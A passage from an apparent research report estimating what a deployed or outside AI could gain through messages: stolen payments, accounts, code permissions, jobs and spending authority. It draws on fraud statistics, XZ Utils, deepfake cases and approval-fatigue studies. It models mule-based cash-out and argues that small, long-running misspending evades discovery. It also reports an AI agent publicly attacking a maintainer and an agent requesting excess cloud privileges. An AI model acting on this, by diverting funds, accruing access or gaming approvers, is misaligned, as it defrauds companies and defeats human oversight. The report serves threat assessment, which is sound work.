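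Insurance claims are better evidence, because a claim usually follows a real incident. Coalition's *Bank Impersonation* (2026) reports that claims for funds transfer fraud, in which money goes to a criminal's account, became 18 percent less frequent in 2025, and the average loss fell 14 percent to $141,000. Woods's *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (2026), which also covers Coalition's claims, reports that claims for BEC, defined as an attacker gaining access to a mailbox, became 30 percent more frequent late that year. Woods thinks AI-enabled automation has contributed to the rise. If attackers got into more mailboxes but diverted fewer payments, payment controls may be holding up fairly well, though this reading is tentative because the two figures cover different parts of the year.

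The claims also give a rough upper limit on how much of this fraud outsiders commit through written messages alone. In Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 39 percent of transfer frauds involved no confirmed email compromise. In 20 percent, criminals sent false instructions straight to a bank, so they had no employee to persuade. If all of these cases are among the 39 percent, 19 percent remain. Outside impostors using only messages could therefore account for at most about 19 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the overlap, and some of those must have involved phone calls.

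### How much the FBI freezes

Once money has left the victim's account, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, and the FBI can ask banks to freeze it. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team coordinates these requests through a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If the money has moved to another account, the team can ask for a freeze there.

In 2025, the FBI used this procedure in 3,900 incidents involving $1.164 billion in attempted theft. It froze $679 million, or 58 percent. Most of the incidents (3,574) were domestic, but the 326 international ones accounted for $172 million of the frozen money, so transfers abroad can sometimes be frozen too.

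The 58 percent rate doesn't apply to all BEC losses. The procedure helps only when a victim reports the fraud while money is still in an account that investigators can identify, and many victims discover it too late for that. Even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, they would amount to less than a sixth of the year's BEC complaints. They also involved more money, averaging about $298,000 each, compared with $123,000 per BEC complaint.

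Many of the incidents weren't BEC. The FBI says most incidents used to be BEC, but in 2025 it saw more cases of tech-support fraud and account takeover, in which criminals gain control of a victim's bank account. It gives a breakdown only for victims aged 60 and over. Of their 642 incidents, 360 were tech-support or account-takeover cases and 104 were BEC or real-estate fraud.

The 58 percent would be misleading if applied to all BEC losses, which were roughly $3 billion. It would imply that the FBI froze about $1.8 billion, more than two and a half times the $679 million it froze for all types of fraud combined. Even if all $679 million had been BEC money, it would equal only 22 percent of BEC losses. Some victims recover money through their banks without the FBI, while some of the frozen money came from other frauds. A reasonable guess is that 70 to 90 percent of the money lost to BEC is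 never recovered.

Insurance Journal (2025) reports that about a quarter of the insurer Coalition's 2024 claims had at least a partial recovery. In 2025, Coalition recovered $21.8 million, an average of $202,000 per incident. That is higher than the average loss of $141,000, which suggests that recoveries are concentrated among large thefts. Coalition says the first 48 hours often decide the outcome.

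Companies in the treasury survey did better. Thirty percent of those that experienced payments fraud recovered more than three quarters of the lost money, and 20 percent recovered nothing. But the survey covers checks and card payments as well as transfers, and it counts each company equally, however much it lost. Forty-eight percent of organizations with revenue under $1 billion recovered less than a tenth of their losses, compared with 31 percent of larger ones. A sender would therefore probably keep a larger share of the money taken from smaller companies than the average recovery rate suggests.

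### The Portland transfer of 2025

Portland lost control of another payment in March 2025, $6.7 million for a water filtration plant. The FBI describes the case without naming the city. *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit*, from the construction trade magazine ENR, reconstructs it from court papers.

In February, someone posing as a contractor's employee emailed the city to change the contractor's bank details and enclosed a supposed letter from a bank. City staff sent a security challenge to the address on file. Nobody answered, so they didn't change the details. The impostor then claimed there was a problem with the city's new supplier system, and a staff member re-sent a password-reset link. The impostor received the link, logged in and added a new bank account. On March 21, the city sent the payment to that account.

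The first check relied on contact details already on file, so it stopped a well-prepared request. The second request succeeded because resetting a password looked like routine technical help, though it had the same effect as approving the new account. According to ENR, the fraud probably began with a breached email system, so the impostor may have used more than messages.

Earlier in March, the defrauded home buyer in Missouri had reported sending money to the same account, and the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze it. When Portland's payment arrived, that bank contacted the city's bank, which confirmed that the payment instructions were false and issued a recall. Without the earlier complaint, the money might well have left the account before anyone in Portland noticed.

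The recall did not immediately return the money to the city. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025) reports that agents obtained a warrant on April 16 and seized $6,748,680 still in the receiving account. The city got it back in late August, five months after the payment (Peel, *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau*, 2025). The freeze probably kept the money in the account, and the seizure allowed the government to return it.

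In the 2022 fraud, Portland discovered the theft a month after paying, when the criminals tried again, and by then the $1.4 million was gone. The city's defences did not stop the payment in either case, and the main difference was how quickly a bank acted afterwards.

### What it takes to collect the money

The sender of a false request also needs a way to receive the payment, usually a bank account in the name of a real person or company. Companies rarely pay fraudsters directly in cryptocurrency. In the treasury survey, 2 percent of organizations reported it as a payment method in BEC, compared with 49 percent for wire transfers.

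An AI can't ordinarily open a bank account for itself, because banks have to identify the person or company behind each account. It could try to persuade someone to open one or lend an existing one. Such mule accounts are common in fraud, and the holder may not know the money is stolen. Zielinski and Thompson (2025) report in *Millions of dollars in Portland city funds redirected in fraud scheme* that the account in the Portland case belonged to a New York law firm. The FBI says the firm was the victim of an overpayment scam, in which someone is sent too much money and asked to forward some of it. The firm was told to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

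Text is probably enough to recruit an unwitting mule, and an AI could carry on many such conversations at once. But each mule adds another person who has to comply. Mules may refuse, keep the money, report it or simply take too long. Delay is expensive, because a mule who waits two days to forward a payment gives the victim's bank most of the time it needs to recall it. Suppose that banks freeze 25 percent of payments, that mules forward 60 percent of the rest, and that they take a tenth as their cut. The sender then keeps 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 40 percent. (The last two figures are assumptions for illustration.)

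Moving stolen money through several accounts makes it harder to trace, but the thief may still lose it. In January 2023, a Massachusetts workers' union sent $6.4 million to the wrong account because of a single email that appeared to come from its investment manager. The money then passed through several intermediary accounts, according to Insurance Journal's *$5 Million Recovered for Union Hit by Spoofed Email* (2025). The Justice Department still secured about $5.3 million, 83 percent of the loss, though this took more than two years.

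Cryptocurrency would suit an AI better, because software can create and control a wallet without a bank's approval. The difficult step is converting a company's bank transfer into cryptocurrency. Exchanges that accept bank transfers generally identify their customers, so the AI would again need a person's account or a person willing to buy the coins. *U.S. Attorney's Office forfeits cryptocurrency and helps victims of business email compromise* shows that investigators can sometimes seize cryptocurrency too.

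An AI can therefore arrange much of the collection by message, but at least one person or company with a verified identity almost always has to take part. It could avoid this requirement by asking for something other than money, such as computing power it can use directly.

### When a video call supplies the proof

In the largest known deepfake fraud against a company, a written message did not at first convince the employee who received it. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. The employee first dismissed it as phishing, according to police statements collected by the AI Incident Database.

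He changed his mind after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake that looked and sounded like a colleague. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that the fraudsters made the video in advance from public clips, and that nobody in it interacted with the employee. The fraudsters then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers, totalling about $25.6 million, to five local bank accounts.

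Text did not convince the employee of the false identity, but once the video call had, written messages were enough to direct the payments. He had good reason to doubt an email, and seeing familiar faces seemed to remove that doubt. But the same people had sent the message and staged the call, so the call gave him no independent evidence. An AI that can only write cannot answer doubts this way. It can send another email or a forged document, but a suspicious reader may distrust these for the same reason as the first message.

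One employee's reaction can't show how often video is what persuades someone to pay. The Massachusetts union paid after one email, and criminals still rely mainly on text. Among organizations that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 7 percent reported deepfake attempts and 70 percent reported BEC or other fraudulent email, according to the Association for Financial Professionals. Video is probably most useful for large or unusual requests, where an employee is likely to want proof.

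An attacker can also fake the third party that an employee uses to verify a payment. Woods describes a 2026 claim in which an employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive. The employee then checked the payment instructions with an outside law firm, which did not exist, and sent $190,000 to Hong Kong. A text-only sender could also invent a law firm, but would struggle if the employee asked to speak to someone there.

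A callback through a contact already on file would have exposed both frauds. The Arup employee contacted head office only after he had made all 15 transfers, and *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that this was how he learned of the deception.

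## Getting accounts, code permissions and jobs by message

An AI can collect access more easily than money, because it needs no bank account to receive a login or the right to change a program. People have obtained passwords and login codes through written messages alone, and in the XZ Utils case they seem to have gained control over software that most Linux systems include. There is much less evidence that text alone can secure a salaried job or a help-desk reset. In the known cases, someone also had to appear on camera, receive a laptop or make a phone call.

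### How access differs from money

A payment happens once, but whoever obtains an account can keep using it until someone notices and revokes it. If the chance of noticing is *d* each day, the access lasts 1 ÷ *d* days on average, so a 1 percent daily chance gives about 100 days. In practice, the chance depends on what the holder does with the account. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes several cases in which hackers waited months, or more than a year, for the balances in a victim's cryptocurrency wallets to grow before stealing anything. A few months without suspicious activity are therefore weak evidence that an account's holder is legitimate.

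The value of access depends on the permissions that come with it. A warehouse clerk's login may open only stock records, while a supplier's login to a payment system can be worth millions. In Portland, resending one reset link led to a $6.7 million transfer. Access can also lead to more access, because whoever controls a mailbox receives the reset links for other accounts and can write from an address that colleagues trust.

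A company can end further use by closing the account, but that doesn't retrieve files that the holder has already copied.

### Passwords and second factors

Many companies require a second factor at login, usually a code from a phone app that expires within a minute or so, or a prompt that the user approves. A stolen password alone is then not enough to log in. So although 5 percent of university staff entered data in a lateral-phishing trial, a real attacker might have got into fewer than 5 percent of accounts. The FBI recommends a second factor wherever possible, particularly for webmail, remote connections and accounts that reach critical systems.

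Someone who trusts a message enough to enter a password may also hand over the second factor. In September 2025, an attacker phished Josh Junon, known online as Qix, who maintained popular packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. According to Field Effect's *Developer Identity Used as Entry Point for npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an email posing as npm support tricked him into resetting his two-factor credentials, which gave the attacker full control of his account. The email used a look-alike domain that was four days old.

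The attacker used the broad but brief access gained through the message to add code for stealing cryptocurrency to 18 packages. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes researchers who were surprised that someone with such wide reach attempted so little, and noted that developers dealt with the problem within hours.

Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, removes the secret that an employee could give away. The user's device stores a cryptographic key and never reveals it. At login, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the browser ties the signature to that site's address. A look-alike site has a different address, so the device has no key for it, even if the employee believes the message. The protection is weaker if the site still accepts a typed code as a backup.

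This kind of login would probably have stopped the fake npm page. It doesn't stop an employee from installing a harmful program, a help desk from registering a new device for an impostor, or a person from knowingly sharing control with someone they have come to trust.

### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of free programs for compressing files, as an unpaid hobby. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions and then hid a backdoor in one. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how this happened, largely from the project's mailing list and code history.

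| Date | What Jia Tan gained | Who granted it |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2022 | First change accepted under Jia Tan's email address | Collin |
| October 28, 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub, a code-hosting site | Presumably Collin |
| November 30, 2022 | Listing as a maintainer, with a shared address for bug reports | Collin |
| By December 30, 2022 | The right to add code directly | Presumably Collin |
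| March 18, 2023 | First release published | Nobody else had to approve it |
| March 20, 2023 | Bug reports from Google's automated testing service | Jia Tan changed the service's settings |
| January 19, 2024 | Control of the project's web page | Jia Tan moved it, presumably with Collin's help |

Jia Tan's first patch, in October 2021, was a harmless settings file. More patches followed, and they still look fine. From April to June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and little time. The security journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes.

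*Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that this pressure worked. It may well have helped, but the dates leave room for doubt. When Collin wrote on May 19 that Jia Tan might take a bigger role, Kumar had only begun to complain, and Ens had just sent a first message, asking whether anyone still maintained a related program. Collin was an overworked volunteer who had already accepted several of Jia Tan's patches. He might have promoted a reliable contributor without any pressure, persuaded mostly by the useful work.

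As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval, The Intercept (2024) reports, so the project had no segregation of duties. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor's code, disguised as test files of a kind nobody would expect to be readable. The instructions that activated it were only in the release package published the next day, not in the public source code where a reviewer might have looked.

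The backdoor affected SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to computers remotely, on versions of Linux that connected it to the compression library. It would have let the attacker run any command on those computers without logging in. Permission to edit one small project could therefore have given the attacker access to computers at many companies that had never heard of Jia Tan.

That required more persuasion, because the teams that assemble Linux systems had to adopt the new version. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about it and filed a request with Ubuntu. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen," who seems to have no other online presence, asked Debian to adopt the new version, and Debian did so two days later.

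Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, he became curious about slow response times and memory-checking errors and traced the problem to the compression library. He alerted Debian privately on March 28 and the public on March 29. Fedora had put the backdoored version in a beta release and its development version, and Debian had it in the versions it uses for testing.

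Jia Tan spent about 14 months earning the right to add code directly, then held it for almost 14 more before misusing it. The backdoor stayed secret for 34 days. Even a patient sender can lose access by misusing it.

XZ Utils is the best-documented case of someone gaining lasting authority by writing. The public record consists of emails and code. Some contact took place off the mailing list and could have included a phone call, but there is no sign that Collin required one. The backdoor was a technical attack, but it depended on authority gained through messages and good work.

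The case applies only partly to companies, because Collin could promote a stranger by himself, while an employer would usually ask for an identity document and a second opinion. It is also one success out of an unknown number of attempts. An AI would have some advantages in such a campaign, since it could write useful patches for hundreds of projects at once and could easily wait two years.

### Attempts on other maintainers in 2025 and 2026

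The closest parallel to XZ Utils is a much quicker attack in July 2025 on an npm package called *is*. An attacker who had hijacked a former maintainer's account wrote to Jordan Harband, the main maintainer, and claimed that npm had removed the account as an owner by mistake. Harband restored the account's rights. He later said he had been irritated that npm would remove an owner without telling the others, and OpenSourceMalware argues that his irritation made him easier to deceive. The attack did not depend on stealing Harband's password, so a stronger login on his own account would not have helped. But a stranger with no history on the project would have had a harder time persuading him.

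Ordinary phishing can also compromise many packages at once when its target maintains them. RH-ISAC's *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised Through Maintainer Phishing Attack* describes a June 2026 incident in which attackers phished one maintainer and used the account to publish harmful versions of 144 packages.

In the most serious recent case, the attacker relied on what looked like an online meeting rather than on text. At the end of March 2026, someone published a harmful version of Axios, a JavaScript package with nearly 100 million downloads a week. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, reports that the attacker had posed as a real company. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) quotes the maintainer's account. During what looked like a Microsoft Teams meeting, he installed a supposedly missing component, which gave the attacker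 remote control of his computer.

The FBI describes what appears to be the same incident, without naming the package, and attributes it to North Korean state hackers. The hackers send invitations from hijacked accounts, then play recorded webcam footage of earlier victims so the target sees a familiar face. They have stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency this way in 18 months. As in the Arup fraud, video establishes the false identity, and a typed message then gives the harmful instruction.

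According to the security company Socket, cited in The Hacker News (2026), attackers had approached several other maintainers of important JavaScript projects in a similar way and failed. These reports don't give a success rate, because only the maintainers who came forward are known.

Stricter publishing rules offer limited protection. Under npm's "trusted publishing," users can verify who released a package and through what process. Adventures in Nodeland notes that this does not show whether the person meant to release it. Such a check also would not have exposed Jia Tan, who was entitled to publish.

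An AI that openly asks for a role in a project faces a different obstacle. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Willison (2026) reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request and that the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh had cited the agent's own website when explaining why he closed the request, according to Mossdorf in *WTF*.

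One refusal is weak evidence of how other projects would respond. Still, Jia Tan benefited from being taken for a helpful person, and maintainers who now receive many AI-written patches may want more proof that a contributor is one. The public attack was also a poor substitute for the pressure on Collin, who thought he was hearing from his own users.

### North Korean remote workers

A job provides both wages and access, often for months. North Korea has placed thousands of remote IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Treasury estimates that these schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024.

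| Case | Companies | Revenue | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, sentenced July 2025 | 311 | Over $17 million | About $55,000 |
| Wang and Wang, sentences announced April 2026 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena, charged 2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | About $43,000 |
| Prince and others, one guilty plea November 2025 | Over 64 | $943,000 | About $15,000 |

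Most of the defendants were Americans who helped the workers. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) covers Christina Chapman's case, which involved 68 stolen identities according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*. Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026) covers the charges against Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, which have not yet been proven in court.

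All these averages are less than half of the $123,000 mean for business email compromise. They also overstate what the companies lost in wages, because they generally got some work in return. Being paid for work is closer to a sale than to a theft, even if the worker lied about who they were. Other costs can be substantial, though. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* puts the legal fees, network repairs and other damages in the Wang case at $3 million or more.

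The access these jobs give may be worth more than the salary. Workers in the Wang case reached source code and other sensitive data. Between January and April 2024, one of their overseas partners took files, including some under US arms-export controls, from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that these workers almost always take data, since most of them must record their screens to account for their working day. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that a federal agency had also hired one of these workers.

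Much of the hiring process works by text, including applications, messages to recruiters and most of the daily work. Several steps do not:

- **Interviews.** Some workers pay a stand-in to appear on camera, and helpers also attend later meetings on their behalf.
- **Physical checks.** Two Americans took drug tests for workers overseas, according to the Justice Department. The FBI has also seen workers pay people to give fingerprints.
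- **Laptops.** Employers usually post a computer to the new employee's supposed home. Matthew Knoot received such laptops at his homes in Nashville and installed remote-access software on them, so that a worker in China would appear to be in Tennessee, as the Justice Department describes. Chapman kept more than 90 machines and shipped 49 other devices abroad.
- **Wages.** Helpers opened bank accounts, and in the Wang case set up shell companies, to receive the pay and send it on.

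An AI could do the written parts of this process and probably much of the job itself. North Korean workers already pay freelancers a fraction of their salary to do entire assignments, so whoever wins the job doesn't have to do the work. But none of these cases shows that text alone can win a salaried job at a company that interviews on camera and mails new hires a laptop.

Text may be enough to recruit the helpers. The FBI describes fake job advertisements that use invented stories to explain simple tasks, such as hosting a laptop or attending an interview. The helpers were also fairly cheap. In the Wang case, six of them received nearly $700,000, equal to about 14 percent of the revenue. Three helpers in Georgia received about $59,000, less than 5 percent of the $1.28 million their scheme brought in.

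Relying on helpers is also risky because investigators can find their homes. Greig reports that in September 2026, officers searched more than 40 residences in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five per home, which fits the FBI's observation that the organizers now spread their laptops over more locations. Losing one helper does the organizers less harm than it used to, but they have to recruit more people, any of whom could refuse or report them.

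In 2025 the FBI received 691 employment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $12.6 million. The mean loss was about $18,000, compared with $224,000 for business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI says the direct losses are small because the goal generally seems to be access to private computer networks. If so, the loss figures miss most of the harm. The FBI mainly describes AI being used to fake voices, and perhaps video, in online interviews, so the complaints are better evidence of what the attackers wanted than of what written messages can achieve.

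### Where attackers pick up the telephone

Help desk staff can undo most login defences. When an employee loses a phone, the staff may reset the password and register a new second factor in the same conversation. An impostor who persuades them gets a working account without having to deceive the account's owner.

In September 2023, intruders disrupted MGM Resorts' hotels and casinos, reportedly after phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. The company estimated the cost at about $100 million. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a similar intrusion in April 2025 and expected it to reduce profits by about £300 million. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used a sophisticated impersonation and got in through a third party. Press accounts also said the attackers had deceived a help desk, though the company has made fewer details public. Both figures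 measure disruption to the business, and the attackers would have received far less, if anything.

A phone call suits this request better than an email. An employee who is locked out can't write from a work account, and an email from an unfamiliar address looks suspicious in a way that a call from an unfamiliar number doesn't. The caller can also answer follow-up questions at once, and a confident voice may reassure staff even if they have never heard the real employee speak.

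Calling has less of an advantage over messaging where staff handle resets by chat and accept written answers to personal questions, because a text-only AI could reply as quickly as a caller.

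## What spending authority an AI deployed in a company gets by asking

An AI that a company has already deployed has an account, a set of permissions and sometimes a budget, and it can ask for more under its own name without having to deceive a help desk. But people delegated the largest sums on record before the AI asked for anything. When AI agents ask, people approve almost all of their small requests but reject a good share of their larger plans.

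### One payment or a continuing limit

An approved payment gives an AI one sum for one purpose. Spending authority is a continuing right to commit the company's money up to a limit, so its value to an AI that misuses it depends on how long the misuse goes unnoticed:

**Expected amount misspent = monthly limit × share misspent ÷ monthly chance of discovery**

Suppose an AI can spend up to $10,000 a month and spends $500 of it on something the company doesn't want. If the company has a 5 percent chance of noticing each month, the misuse lasts 20 months and costs $10,000 on average. The AI would get the same amount by misspending one whole month's budget and losing its authority at once. The chance of discovery probably rises with the share misspent, which favours misspending small amounts for a long time.

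Identity checks don't help against a deployed AI. A callback would only confirm that the AI sent the request, and a payee-name check would pass because the supplier and its account are genuine. North Korean remote workers needed stolen identities and paid helpers to reach a position that a company gives an AI by installing it. That leaves whoever reads the request to judge whether the company needs what the AI is asking for.

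A deployed AI that asks for computing power or a software subscription doesn't need a mule account either, but the company pays for the service through its own accounts and can cancel it.

### How much people delegate without persuasion

The largest published figure is from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, one researcher's agents use $123,000 of AI, the mean loss in a business email compromise complaint, in about 51 working days.

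Median use was just over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), so it quadrupled in about three months or less. Emberson estimates a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 a day by August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

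No AI had to argue for these sums, because researchers start the agents to do work they find useful. List prices overstate the cost to OpenAI, which runs its own models, and other companies presumably spend much less per employee. Still, the figures show how much computing power agents can use without anyone approving each expense. Help Net Security reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, so a researcher who wanted to check everything would have about three days of agent work to read for each day of their own. If a tenth of the median researcher's $2,400 a day went to something other than the assigned work, the diverted spending would total $60,000 a year and might be hard to spot.

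Buying from other companies involves more approvals. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, pay for purchases. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number for that purchase, so the agent never sees the real one. The user approves each payment separately. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, with limits on amount, category or period, which would give the agent continuing spending authority.

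The fingerprint proves who approved the purchase, but it doesn't prove that they read the details.

Sellers can also limit what an agent can do with its spending authority. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets.

Dots and the wallet are for individuals, but payment companies are preparing similar arrangements for businesses. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for a company that authorizes them. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a coffee shop whose agent buys web services and advertising for a campaign. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy more computing and other services by themselves, within limits the user sets. Visa says that agents' payments will be subject to spending limits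 and required approvals, according to Schisgall's *Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*. None of these announcements gives a typical limit, so the best figures on how much agents can spend come from experiments.

### Shops and businesses run by AI

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has helped set up several real businesses with an AI in charge.

| Business | Money the AI received | Result |
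|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's office, 2025 | A small cash balance | Lost money at first, later made a profit |
| Café in Stockholm, from April 2026 | $21,000 | Still unprofitable in November |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Reportedly $100,000 | Losing money in September |
| 15 online businesses, from November 30, 2026 | $1,000 each | All lost money within 77 hours |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the office shop that a modified version of Claude ran under the name Claudius. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius," though the AI had been good at finding suppliers. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which said that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A prepaid balance like this is the simplest kind of spending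 limit, because no request can make the total loss exceed the balance unless someone adds money.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, but people could still manipulate it.

The Stockholm café gave an AI called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, much wider authority. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona could hire staff and order stock. It arranged electricity and internet service, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. So an AI acting for a real business can get other organizations to deal with it normally, although the wholesalers were selling their goods rather than giving them away.

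In about a month, the café spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700. Some of that spending went to setup, but Mona, the AI running the café, also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought the AI had lost track of its earlier orders. In November, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

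Mona kept its position for at least seven months despite these results. Andon Labs runs the café partly to see what happens, so an ordinary owner would probably have stepped in sooner.

Luna, the AI that runs Andon Market, also has authority over staff. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. The shop had few customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

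Andon Labs' latest test gave current models more financial independence but less money. In the test, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses without human help. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, so the test provides little evidence of how well these models could persuade strangers to buy.

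The bank accounts matter more here than the losses, because an AI acting alone would need a person's help to receive money. A company that gives its AI an account removes that obstacle, at least until someone there checks the balance.

Everyone who granted these budgets had already decided to let an AI run something. The budgets, which are still modest, are evidence of how much people will delegate, but not of how often an AI that asks for a bigger budget gets one.

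People may also be slow to notice when an agent serves them badly. Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each for AI agents to trade with on their behalf. The employees whose agents used weaker models did worse, but a survey afterwards found that they hadn't noticed. This was a small group of volunteers, and an individual can't easily compare their deals with everyone else's. A company might have the same difficulty judging an AI buyer without a human buyer for comparison.

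### How readily people approve an agent's requests

The best measurements of how often people approve an AI's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

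The 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97 percent of the commands were safe and useful. A test of how carefully people read has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

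Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Habit is the most likely explanation, but testers who click without reading may also get through more requests, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful than average from the start.

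The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing human review with an automated check, which gave it a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of human review. But even if the refusal rate were three times as high, a majority would still have approved.

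If each harmful request independently has a 13.6 percent chance of refusal, the chance that five in a row all pass is about 48 percent. At the 5 percent refusal rate for long sessions, that chance drops below half at 14 requests. A refusal also does limited damage to a deployed AI, unless it makes someone review the requests they have already approved.

Many users approve commands in advance instead of one at a time. Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. These users gave the AI continuing permission mostly to avoid interruptions, without the AI having to argue for it.

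An AI's request for a larger budget is probably more like a plan, which users read and often reject, than like a command. Most people can judge a sum in dollars more easily than a line of code, and a manager sees far fewer budget requests in a day than a programmer sees permission requests. The 61 percent approval rate for plans is therefore a better starting point than the 97 percent rate for commands. Even 61 percent may be too high for money, because the users had asked for the work that the plans described. Small repeated purchases are more like commands, and people might well start approving them without reading them.

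### Sound, mistaken and deceptive requests

A high approval rate can be good for the company. Suppose an AI asks for more computing power, gives its real reasons, and uses the power for an experiment that is worth the cost. The AI has gained authority through persuasion, but the company has lost nothing. Such a request should count towards an estimate of what an AI can obtain only if the AI later uses the authority for another purpose.

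A mistaken request can cost the company money without anyone intending it, as with Mona's rubber gloves. Inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated reviewer blocked this because it went far beyond the task. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude was trying to gain power, but a person who approves requests by habit would have given it full control anyway.

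A deceptive request gives a false reason, such as saying that computing power is for a customer's project when the AI plans to use it for something else. The approver may see much the same words as in an honest request, and good writing makes any request more persuasive. The difference appears mainly in records the AI doesn't control, such as those showing how it used its last budget. Honest mistakes also tend not to favor any one outcome. An AI that orders too many napkins one week and runs out of bread the next is probably confused, but one whose errors keep giving it more access deserves a closer look.

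A manager whose project would benefit from more computing power has little reason to question the project's AI when it asks for some. Having someone outside the project approve increases above a set amount would help.

### How losses rise with an offender's rank

Cases of employee theft give some idea of what greater authority is worth to someone who misuses it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that examiners around the world investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

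| Offender's position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Median loss ÷ median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
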